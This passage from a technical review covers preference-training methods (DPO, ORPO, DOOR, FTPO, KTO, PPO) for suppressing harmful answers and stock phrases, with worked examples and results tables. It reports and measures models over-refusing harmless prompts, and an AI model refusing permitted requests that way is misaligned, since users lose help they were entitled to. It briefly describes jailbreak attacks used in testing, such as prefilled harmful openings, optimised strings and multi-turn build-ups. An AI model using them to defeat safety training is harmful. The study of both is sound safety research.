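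When training favours "No" over "Never", it moves the prompt's hidden embedding in the direction of No's unembedding minus Never's. This changes the score of any token z in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

where W stands for a token's unembedding. As an invented illustration, take lists of two numbers, where the first is high for negative words and the second for plain, everyday ones. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (2, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1). Its inner product with "Yes" is 2, and with "No" it is 0. "Never" is the more negative word, so moving away from it means moving away from negative answers in general, and "Yes" gains. Training also changes the unembedding of "No" itself, which raises its score, so displacement happens only when the movement of the hidden embedding outweighs this.

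Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every position. Write H<sub>w</sub> for the sum of these along the favoured response and H<sub>l</sub> for the sum along the disfavoured one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, as

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where the last term is the inner product of H<sub>w</sub> with itself. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement. The exact theory weights each pair of positions separately. Razin and colleagues found that most of these weights were positive in practice and set them all to one.

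"Unintentional Unalignment" tested the CHES score, which measures how similarly a model represents the two responses in a pair. It ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each set. The favoured responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this loss, so it depends on how similar the responses are inside the model rather than how similar their wording is.

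### Filtering the pairs

Razin and colleagues then returned to the refusal data and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. They adjusted for length because the plain score tends to be high when the disfavoured response is longer. DPO on the filtered pairs raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the rates fell again when they kept more.

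Most high-scoring pairs consisted of two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either type alone lowered the refusal rate. The Hausa study suggested that pairs of two safe answers add little to DPO training, and these results suggest that they can also do harm. A simpler filter that drops every pair of two refusals or two non-refusals might capture much of the benefit.

Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement is usually catastrophic. Developers have used DPO successfully for general helpfulness, where many responses are acceptable and a shift from one to another does little harm. Refusal training is riskier because the alternative to a refusal may be a harmful answer.

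### Where does the probability go?

Ren and Sutherland (2024) argue in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that much of the probability removed from a penalised response goes to whatever response the model already found most likely. They call this the squeezing effect, and it follows from how softmax works. A training step that lowers the log-probability of one response also raises the score of every other response in proportion to its current probability, so the responses that were already likely gain the most.

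The table works this out for four invented responses whose scores can move freely, with one training step of size 1.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After a penalty on Z | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After a penalty on W | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Penalising the unlikely response Z lowers its probability by less than 0.01 but raises W's by 0.10, almost all of which comes from X and Y. Penalising the likely response W has a milder effect, and X, Y and Z all become more likely. The squeezing effect is thus strongest when the disfavoured response was already unlikely, as is often the case when people or other models wrote the training responses.

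Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of response, including paraphrases of the favoured and disfavoured ones. During DPO, every kind they tracked became less likely. However, the total log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the favoured response rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. The most likely tokens do not necessarily make a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration of probability on them explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same concentration in a small Pythia model, where responses that were already unlikely lost a disproportionate amount of probability.

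Their counterintuitive remedy was to run supervised fine-tuning on both the favoured and the disfavoured responses before DPO, so that the disfavoured ones were no longer rare when the penalty began. The resulting model was at first slightly worse than one fine-tuned on favoured responses alone, but after four passes of DPO it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

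Razin and colleagues dispute that squeezing causes displacement. Squeezing describes only the downward push, but DPO also pushes the favoured response up. They prove that the favoured response never loses probability if the hidden embeddings stay fixed and responses are single tokens. In the invented example, if the three scores could move independently, DPO would reach the same loss of 0.189 with the polite refusal at about 0.76, the curt one at 0.10 and the harmful answer at 0.14. Result A requires training to change hidden embeddings that all the responses share. Some later work, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, treats squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon. It seems better to separate them, since squeezing may explain where probability ends up but not why the favoured response loses it.

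The two accounts also lead to different advice about data. Ren and Sutherland's analysis favours on-policy data, because a model rarely gives its own responses a very low probability. Razin and colleagues used on-policy data, but their Llama model still lost more than half of its refusals and their Gemma model lost about a third. A model that already behaves well will often write two similar responses, and such pairs cause displacement.

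### Does a supervised term prevent it?

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) states that ORPO's supervised term stops training from pushing probability away from the preference data. The invented example shows how far that is true. If each response is a single token, its per-token average is its probability, and ORPO's loss is as follows.

| | Polite refusal | Curt refusal | Harmful answer | ORPO loss, λ = 0.1 | ORPO loss, λ = 1 |
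|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.729 | 1.050 |
| Result A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.924 | 0.992 |
| Result B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.226 | 0.251 |
| Result C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.602 | 0.640 |

Results A and B have the same DPO loss, but B has a far lower ORPO loss. When the penalty weight λ is small, A has a higher ORPO loss than the starting point, so training that lowers the loss should not end there. When λ is 1, A has a lower loss than the starting point, even though the favoured response has become less likely. This fits Hong and colleagues' Mistral run with λ at 1.0, where favoured and disfavoured responses both became less likely.

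Result C is the more worrying case for ORPO. The favoured response has gained probability, so there is no displacement, and the loss has fallen at both values of λ. Yet the model now refuses 60% of the time instead of 80%, because the curt refusal lost 0.25 in probability and most of that went to the harmful answer. A supervised term protects the favoured response but not other acceptable responses that resemble the disfavoured one.

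Razin and colleagues also ran the closest experiment, adding a supervised term to DPO on the unfiltered refusal data. This stopped the refusal rates from falling, but filtering the pairs raised them more. They did not test ORPO, and they list it among the methods for which the question is open.

Another approach is to change the penalty itself. Pipano and colleagues propose a loss called SquaredPO, which pulls a response's probability back towards its reference value more strongly the further it has fallen. In the summarisation task, favoured responses still lost probability, but much less, and only 4.21% of those that fell in the first pass kept falling throughout. After four passes, a judge model preferred the DPO model's summaries to the untrained model's 34.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for SquaredPO. For vision-language models, *ACPO* (2026) applies most of the pressure to the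 disfavoured response, which kept the favoured one's probability fairly steady.

### Two objectives in place of one

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, object that DPO ties two jobs together. Once the gap between a refusal and a harmful answer is wide enough, DPO stops pushing on both, even if the refusal is still unlikely. Their method, DOOR, gives each job its own term. A supervised term raises the probability of the refusal and keeps pushing however wide the gap is. A separate penalty,

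$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\bigl(1 + r^{\beta}\bigr)$$

lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Here r is that probability divided by its value under the reference model, so the penalty fades as the answer becomes rarer than it was there. The supervised term also trains the model to refuse after the opening words of a harmful answer, so that it learns to stop partway. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to tokens that mark a refusal, such as "cannot".

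The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The first three columns give harmful-answer rates under three attacks: writing the start of a harmful answer for the model, adding an optimised string to the request (GCG), and building up to the request over several turns. The last column gives refusal rates on XSTest, which Zhao and colleagues use to measure over-refusal. The supervised row includes the same training on partly harmful answers.

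| | Prefilled start | Added string | Several turns | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

DOOR did better than DPO in every column. But supervised fine-tuning alone achieved most of the gain against prefilled answers, so the separate penalty seems to matter more against added strings. No method helped much over several turns, perhaps because the training data contained no long conversations, as Zhao and colleagues suggest.

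They also measured displacement directly. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave refusal wording a lower probability than the original model did. But its harmful-answer rate under the same attack fell from 54.7% to 21.0%, so the displacement was not catastrophic. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' theory, because each pair in this study contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer.

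### Banned phrases

The same problem arises when developers suppress stock phrases, but here the result is poor writing. In *Antislop*, Paech and colleagues address it by adding terms to the loss for responses that the preference pair does not name. Their method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), trains on one token at a time. The prompt is an unfinished text, such as a story that has reached "Once upon a time, Princess". The disfavoured token is "Elara", and the favoured tokens are several plausible alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya".

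The loss has three parts. One part raises the score of each favoured token above that of the disfavoured token and switches off once the gap reaches a set margin. Another lets the scores of these named tokens move freely within a small range and penalises larger changes. The last holds every other token in the vocabulary near its original score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N}\bigl(s_j - s_j^{\text{ref}}\bigr)^2$$

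Here N is the set of tokens that the example does not name, and s<sub>j</sub> is the score of token j. Using scores avoids a side effect of using probabilities, where changing one token's probability also changes every other token's.

The training data come from a sampler that checks the model's output for banned phrases during generation. When one appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and picks another continuation. Each correction provides a training example. The table gives results for Gemma-3-12B with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned phrases. A judge model rated writing quality out of 100. Diversity measures the range of vocabulary, scaled so that the original model scores 100.

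| | Phrases removed | Writing quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 / 4,000 / 8,000 | 92% / 90% / 83% | 68.9 / 67.3 / 67.5 | 101 / 98 / 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 / 4,000 / 8,000 | 82% / 81% / 81% | 63.0 / 58.2 / 54.6 | 91 / 82 / 74 |

Paech and colleagues report that DPO lowered quality by 6 to 15 points, but the drop in these scores is 5 to 13. Either way, FTPO removed more phrases than DPO and kept quality within about 1% of the original or slightly above it. The squeezing effect would predict DPO's shrinking vocabulary, but Paech and colleagues did not test that explanation.

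Training on single tokens cannot explain the difference, because the DPO runs used the same single-token examples, with one favoured token each. The limits on how far scores can move seem to matter most. With the margin switch-off disabled, FTPO removed 98% of the phrases, but quality fell to 19.6 and the model repeated single words. Without the limit on the named tokens, it removed 95% and quality fell to 39.7. A higher β also makes DPO change the model less. On a list of 1,000 phrases, β = 1.0 kept quality loss under 1% but removed only 74.7% of the phrases, against 94.4% for FTPO.

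The main results, from 1,000 held-out prompts in the same Reddit collection as the training prompts, show that these gains carried over to new prompts. Paech and colleagues found a similar pattern on 96 prompts from EQ-Bench, a different creative writing test. Both sets ask for fiction, so the results don't show whether the phrases would also disappear from emails or reports. The researchers also report that their methods still allowed a banned phrase when a prompt asked for a story using it exactly three times. FTPO removed 89% of a 1,000-phrase list from Mistral-Small but only 66% from Llama-3.3-70B, where they trained just the output layer because the model was prone to repetition.

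Even FTPO does not determine which phrases replace the banned ones. The software can therefore run extra rounds that check the model's writing again for phrases that have become overused since the first list took effect.

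## Does suppression hold on prompts from other sources?

Harmful answers usually become more common again when prompts come from a source that was absent from the training data. The size of this increase varies a great deal even for a single loss, most clearly for ORPO. Janiak and colleagues found that ORPO's suppression carried over worse than that of any other preference method they tested. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, however, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that three models gave fewer harmful answers to shifted prompts after ORPO than after supervised fine-tuning. These findings can both be true because the two teams compared ORPO with different alternatives and trained it on different data. Across the available studies, the training data and the starting model seem to explain more of the variation than the loss does.

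### One set of pairs, four losses

Janiak and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on general instructions. From this checkpoint they trained separate models with ORPO, DPO, KTO and PPO. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, and raises or lowers their probability relative to a frozen reference model. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model trained on the preference pairs. All four methods used the same mixture of general preference data and 10,796 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe response.

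The table gives harmful-answer rates at temperature 0.1, where a model nearly always picks its most probable next token. Figures in brackets are reductions relative to the supervised baseline.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF (held-out) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| ORPO | 7.4% (−57%) | 39.0% (−33%) | 50.1% (−45%) |
| KTO | 4.5% (−74%) | 31.2% (−46%) | 37.1% (−59%) |
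| PPO | 6.1% (−65%) | 18.0% (−69%) | 0.4% (−99.6%) |
| DPO | 1.9% (−89%) | 12.6% (−78%) | 2.6% (−97%) |

Raising the temperature to 1.0, which makes the answers more varied, did not change the ranking of the methods on any of the three collections.

The baseline was fine-tuned only on general instructions, with no safe replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, so it shows how the model behaved before preference training. The table therefore doesn't show whether ORPO suppresses harmful answers better than supervised fine-tuning on the same safe responses would.

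Before any safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 17.4% of the held-out prompts and 91.4% of the DataAdvisor prompts. After ORPO, those rates were 7.4% and 50.1%. Much of the gap between ORPO's two rates therefore reflects the higher baseline on DataAdvisor. Relative to the baseline, ORPO removed 57% of harmful answers on held-out prompts and 45% on DataAdvisor, so it lost some of its effect, but much less than the raw rates imply. It was already the weakest of the four methods on held-out prompts.

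There is also no single scale of distance from the training data. Models trained with ORPO and KTO gave harmful answers more often on DataAdvisor than on BeaverTails, while those trained with DPO and PPO did so less often. One possible reason is that DataAdvisor's requests are easy to recognise as harmful once a model has learned to refuse in general, but nobody has tested this.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO generalised poorly because of the supervised term in its loss. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because KTO has no supervised term and still lost much of its effect on both shifted collections. ORPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was also eight times that of DPO and KTO, and each model made five passes over the data. A different learning rate or fewer passes might have changed the ranking.

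Training with PPO reduced harmful answers far more than using its reward model only to select answers. Janiak and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the supervised baseline. At temperature 1.0, the selected answers were still harmful 73.9% of the time on DataAdvisor, compared with 2.0% for the model trained with PPO. Selection can return a refusal only if at least one of the 16 answers is a refusal, whereas training changes which answers the model writes.

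Over-refusal was low for every method (at most 2.2% at temperature 0.1). But the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, such as a request to estimate how long it takes to paint a room, so this result doesn't show whether DPO achieved its low harmful-answer rates partly by refusing harmless requests that look dangerous.

### ORPO against supervised fine-tuning

Nguyen and colleagues included prompts from other sources. They compared supervised fine-tuning, ORPO and reasoning-augmented supervised fine-tuning, in which the example responses begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The safety data came from BeaverTails, which Janiak and colleagues had used as an out-of-distribution test set.

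The harmful prompts included 2,000 from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests written to get past a model's safety training. Another 420 came from StrongREJECT and consisted of 60 requests, each written in seven forms, only one of which was a direct request. The test for over-refusal used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

| | WildJailbreak, harmful answers | StrongREJECT, harmful answers | XSTest, over-refusal |
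|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, before training | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| **Gemma-2-9B**, before training | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| **Qwen3-8B**, before training | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
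| Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest harmful-answer rate for every model on both collections. On WildJailbreak the differences are far too large to be sampling noise. On StrongREJECT they are clear for Llama and Gemma, but for Qwen the 95% intervals for ORPO (2.1% to 5.7%) and supervised fine-tuning (5.0% to 10.0%) overlap slightly.

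Along with this gain, ORPO increased over-refusal. ORPO models refused about a third of the harmless XSTest prompts, and Gemma's over-refusal rate rose from 0.4% to 31.6%. Supervised fine-tuning did worse than ORPO on both suppression and over-refusal. With reasoning added, Gemma refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 38.6% of the WildJailbreak prompts.

These tests change both the source and the form of the requests, so their results are harder to interpret than those from another set of plain requests. One form can also account for most of the failures. The Qwen model trained with ORPO gave harmful answers to about 16 of the 420 StrongREJECT prompts, and about 11 of those were requests with the vowels removed.

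The scoring of over-refusal adds some uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues searched the answers for refusal phrases, which gave a rate of 31.6% for Gemma's ORPO model. Llama Guard 3, the harm classifier they used for the other tests, gave 0.8%, but it is unsuited to measuring over-refusal because a needless refusal contains nothing harmful. Phrase matching has its own errors, and the model's answers also varied between runs. When the researchers ran the model twice on 256 harmless prompts, 18 answers changed from refusal to compliance. A difference as small as that between 36.0% and 31.6% therefore means little.

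### Were the training sets matched?

The training data differed between the methods Nguyen and colleagues compared, in ways that could affect the result, although they describe the data as fixed. Both supervised methods used 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction collection, and 4,000 came from BeaverTails. To get pairs for ORPO, they matched the 4,000 BeaverTails prompts with the original collection, which gave 11,179 training examples. They do not report how many of these have harmless prompts.

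If all 11,179 examples concern safety, ORPO used nearly three times as many safety examples as supervised fine-tuning, and none of the 16,000 general instructions. It also involved less training overall, with about 262 weight updates (three passes in batches of 128) against 469 for supervised fine-tuning.

This mismatch matters because the penalty weight was small. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.1, and at that weight the supervised term dominated in the earlier worked pair. Their ORPO runs may therefore have been close to supervised fine-tuning on the favoured BeaverTails responses, with a light penalty added. Much of ORPO's advantage could come from training on more safety examples. A useful control would be supervised fine-tuning on only the favoured responses from the same 11,179 examples. Any advantage ORPO still had over that control would be due to the penalty.

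Scores on general knowledge fit the idea that the data mattered. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, the ORPO version of Llama got 28.5% right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the supervised version got 35.5%. The ORPO version of Gemma got 45%, and the supervised version got about 53%. Training on fewer general instructions could well lower these scores, though the ORPO loss might also have contributed.

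The over-refusal results fit less well. ORPO had lower over-refusal than supervised fine-tuning in all three models, although a model trained on fewer harmless requests should, if anything, refuse more of them. Contrasting a safe response with an unsafe one may have taught the models a better boundary, or the preferred responses in the ORPO data may have contained fewer flat refusals. The missing control makes it hard to choose between these explanations.

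### Where refusal sits inside the model

Nguyen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the training method changes which parts of a model produce a refusal. They looked at attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and at MLP blocks, which transform the information at each position. To test a part, they ran the model on a harmful prompt but replaced that part's output with its output on a harmless prompt. They measured how far this swap moved the model from a refusal token towards a complying one. An effect of 1 means the swap reproduced the model's behaviour on the harmless prompt, 0 means it changed nothing, and a negative effect means it made refusal more likely.

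In Llama, the results differed by method. Under supervised fine-tuning, the largest effect came from a single attention head, which reduced refusal (−0.33). With reasoning added, one MLP block dominated, at 0.90. Under ORPO, the effects were more spread out across MLP blocks. In Gemma, the effects were fairly even under both supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, between 0.24 and 0.47 for every part examined. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated under all three methods.

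The researchers calculated a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal state on harmful and harmless prompts. Their most consistent finding was that, in all three models, the directions learned through supervised fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction learned with reasoning. They conclude that the training method and the model's architecture both shape how a model computes refusal. None of the methods produced all three properties they wanted: refusal spread over many parts of the model, safety without a loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits could correct.

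Spreading refusal evenly over a model is not enough to make it hold on shifted prompts. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both produced an even spread in Gemma, yet the harmful-answer rates on WildJailbreak were 44.2% and 3.4% respectively. The ranking of Gemma's parts also changed a good deal when the researchers resampled the prompts. A wider spread therefore does not explain why ORPO worked better on shifted prompts in Gemma, although Nguyen and colleagues suggest something similar when they link concentration in attention heads to weakness against disguised requests.

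They also tried to reduce Gemma's over-refusal after ORPO by pushing its internal state away from the refusal direction as it answered. Over-refusal fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the harmful-answer rate on 250 WildJailbreak prompts rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that some of the over-refusal wasn't needed to keep the model safe.

### Safety after training on an ordinary task

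Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tested whether models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests would still do so after fine-tuning on mathematics, engineering, law or cybersecurity. A low harmful-answer rate here means that an existing behaviour survived. It doesn't show whether training on harmful prompts carries over to new ones.

The study compared six methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated some tests on other models. Three of the methods were supervised fine-tuning, DPO and ORPO. The fourth, inoculation prompting, adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts so that the model associates it with those requests. The fifth, conditional fine-tuning, puts a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour before each prompt. The sixth penalises drift from a reference model. All six used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and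 trains a small set of added ones. The harmful requests came from StrongREJECT and were wrapped in five kinds of prompt meant to get past refusals.

According to the abstract of *Objective Matters*, ORPO substantially limits the damage to safety in long training runs. The averages over all training lengths give weaker support for this claim. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the mean harmful-answer rates were as follows.

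| Method | Mean harmful-answer rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 6.8% | 5.8–7.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% | 7.3–9.7% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 7.8–10.4% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 8.1–10.9% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 8.7–11.5% |
| Penalty on drift | 11.5% | 9.9–13.1% |

ORPO's interval overlaps supervised fine-tuning's and touches DPO's. On the other three tasks, every method averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, all the intervals overlapped, and ORPO never had the lowest rate. Overlapping intervals leave little basis for ranking the methods, though they do not prove that the methods are equal.

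Averages could hide differences between methods that appear only late in training. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the methods differed little at 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens but much more at 200,000 to 400,000, where supervised fine-tuning and DPO became more vulnerable and ORPO stayed less so. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, ORPO had a harmful-answer rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems, compared with 9.3% and 73.5% for inoculation prompting. ORPO's harmful-answer rate was thus less than one percentage point lower, but it solved far fewer problems.

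There is also some doubt about what they trained. The loss that they print for ORPO is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\bigl(\log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x)\bigr)$$

where the first term is the supervised loss. Unlike the original, this version compares log-probabilities instead of log-odds, and read literally it uses totals for whole responses instead of per-token averages. Suppose that both responses have 100 tokens, with average log-likelihoods of −0.5 and −0.6. The difference between the totals is 10, so the penalty before weighting is only 0.00005. The original ORPO penalty for the same pair is 0.58. The printed loss would hardly push these two responses apart, whereas the original would still push strongly.

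The paper's printed DPO loss also omits the reference model. The formula for the drift penalty has the wrong sign, so code that followed it exactly would reward drift. These errors may be in the paper but not in the code. Until someone checks the code, the results are weak evidence about standard ORPO and DPO.

The comparison also did not fully isolate the effect of the loss function. Vennemeyer and colleagues used unsafe responses as the disfavoured ones in the preference data, which gave ORPO and DPO a direct safety signal that plain supervised fine-tuning lacked. This could explain ORPO's small advantage over supervised fine-tuning, but not why DPO, which had the same signal, did no better.

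### Why the results differ

Janiak and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both found that ORPO lowered harmful-answer rates on shifted prompts compared with the starting model. Nguyen and colleagues did not test DPO or PPO, so their results do not contradict the finding that ORPO was weaker than those two. The two studies therefore disagree less than they first appear to, but the difference in the size of the effect still needs explaining. ORPO removed 33% and 45% of harmful answers on the two shifted collections in the older model, but 61% to 94% on WildJailbreak in the three newer ones.

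| | Starting model for ORPO | Safety data for ORPO | λ | Learning rate | Judge of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janiak and colleagues | LLaMA-7B after general supervised fine-tuning | 10,796 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.5 | 0.000008 | Llama-3.1-70B, using a reference answer |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Three base models | 11,179 examples built from BeaverTails | 0.1 | 0.00001 | Llama Guard 3 |
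| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Models that already refused | Unsafe disfavoured responses in task data | 0.05 | 0.00002 | Classifier from StrongREJECT |

The base model matters. With the same ORPO data and settings, Gemma gave harmful answers to 3.4% of WildJailbreak prompts and Llama to 21.8%. LLaMA-7B is older than either and was trained on about a tenth as much text as Llama 3.1. It may have been worse at recognising what harmful requests have in common, which would make a general rule harder to learn from the same number of pairs.

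The starting checkpoint may also matter. Janiak and colleagues applied ORPO to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, including many harmful ones, so training had to reverse an established behaviour. The models in the second study learned to follow instructions and to refuse at the same time, and those in the third could already refuse.

The penalty weight and the learning rate explain less. ORPO's learning rates in the first two studies were almost the same. Its penalty weight was five times higher in the first study, where it did worse, so a weak penalty can't be the reason for its poor results there. The learning rate is a more serious concern when comparing ORPO with DPO within the first study, because their rates were very different.

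Finally, differences in the *judge* make it unsafe to compare rates between studies, since Wan and colleagues showed that changing the scorer can multiply a harmful-answer rate several times. The judge is less likely to have produced the ranking of losses within one study. Human annotators agreed with the judge used by Janiak and colleagues on 98.4% of safety decisions. That judge, Llama-3.1-70B, had also drafted the reference answers for the two shifted collections, so it might have favoured long refusals in its own style. But on DataAdvisor, PPO's refusals rarely offered much guidance, and the judge still rated almost none of its answers harmful.

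### Does the loss or the data matter more?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran the most direct test in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They varied the loss and the training data, and measured how models trained on one kind of prompt performed on another. Their largest shift was from summarising informal Reddit posts to summarising news articles. They scored each model by how often a judge model rated its summary above a human one.

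After supervised fine-tuning on only Reddit data, Llama-3.1-8B won 36.1% of comparisons on news prompts. Adding a DPO stage raised this to 58.1%, so preference training helped on prompts from a new source too. Two reinforcement learning methods did about as well, with PPO reaching 59.7% and GRPO, which scores several answers to the same prompt relative to one another, reaching 58.8%.

Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless describe losses that train on fixed data, such as DPO and ORPO, as brittle when the source of the prompts changes. They base this on the drop in win rate from Reddit to news, which was 31.8 points for DPO, 25.7 for ORPO and only 3.8 for GRPO. The drop is a poor guide to transfer because it depends on the starting score. DPO won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit and GRPO won 62.6%, but the two were almost level on news. These figures give a developer who cares about performance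 on new prompts little reason to prefer GRPO.

Changing the data had a larger effect. The researchers had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, write a new summary of each news article, and used it as the favoured response and the original human summary as the disfavoured one.

| Loss | Win rate on news after training on these pairs |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.4% |
| KTO | 83.0% |
| ORPO | 82.4% |
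| DPO | 78.5% |

With the new data, the choice of loss changed the win rate by at most five points, while switching from the Reddit data to the new data raised DPO's win rate by 20 points. To check whether this gain came merely from better summaries, Karouzos and colleagues also had the larger model summarise Reddit posts. DPO trained on those summaries had a win rate of 62.9% on news, so most of the gain came from training on news articles. With only a tenth of the new data, ORPO's win rate was 82.6%, about the same as with the full set.

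The starting checkpoint also affected the results when the loss and preference data stayed the same. A model trained with DPO on Reddit pairs after supervised fine-tuning on news won 56.8% of news comparisons. Adding a supervised stage on Reddit before DPO raised this to 65.6%.

The same study's safety test is more relevant to suppression than its summarisation test. It used cybercrime prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF as the source and prompts about violence and physical harm as the target. The score was the share of answers that an OpenAI moderation model classified as safe. Before training, Llama scored 38.4% on cybercrime and 32.9% on violence. GRPO with a reward model trained on the cybercrime data raised these scores only to 43.9% and 39.5%.

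Karouzos and colleagues conclude that refusal of cybercrime requests does not transfer to violence, but GRPO had barely suppressed harmful answers about cybercrime, so there was little to transfer. The weak suppression may be partly due to the preference labels, which rank two responses by relative safety, so the safer one can still be harmful. By contrast, Janiak and colleagues had kept only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which one response was safe and the other unsafe.

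Where training on cybercrime worked, the effect carried over to violence. Applying KTO directly to the base version of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, raised its score from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence.

Better responses had a much larger effect. When the larger model wrote safe answers to the violence prompts, every method except PPO brought Llama above 95% on violence and above 99% on cybercrime. Training included no cybercrime prompts, so suppression learned on one kind of harm held almost completely on another. However, both kinds of prompt came from the same collection, so the shift was smaller than a move to BeaverTails or DataAdvisor. The test also had no harmless prompts, so it could not detect over-refusal.

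Even with good data, the choice of loss could make the model less safe. Supervised fine-tuning on the new safe answers brought OLMo to 95.6% on violence, but a further stage of DPO on the same data cut this to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. This reverses the ranking found by Janiak and colleagues, where DPO had much lower harmful-answer rates than either method. DPO may have made the safe answers less probable (likelihood displacement), since it has no supervised term to prevent this, but Karouzos and colleagues did not measure those probabilities. The learning rate is another possible cause. Their main text gives the same rate for all three losses, but their appendix gives DPO and ORPO a rate more than ten times that of KTO.

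Training on another model's answers can also bring in that model's habits. After DPO on the new news summaries, about 10% of Llama's summaries began with "The article discusses" and continued with phrases such as "The author argues". The same pattern appeared in 10.5% of the larger model's summaries, but in about 0.2% of human summaries and of those from the model trained on Reddit data.

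## What happens when refusals are the behaviour suppressed?

Developers suppress refusals for two reasons. Makers of ordinary assistants want a model to answer harmless requests that look dangerous while still refusing the dangerous ones, so training has to teach it to tell the two apart. Safety researchers sometimes want a "helpful-only" model, which complies with every request, so that they can measure what a model could do for someone with bad intentions. The main worry in that case is what else the training might remove along with the refusals.

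### Lowering the refusal margin

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* tracks over-refusal partly through the refusal preference margin, which is positive when a refusal is more probable than a helpful answer. The researchers averaged it over harmless prompts held out from training.

The study compared each original model with two versions fine-tuned on the same 500 examples: 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests with answers, and 100 harmless requests that look dangerous, also with answers. Both versions used supervised fine-tuning, and the second added projection, a correction to the gradients.

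| Average margin | Original | Supervised | Supervised with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.187 | −0.086 | −0.141 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.215 | −0.093 | −0.118 |
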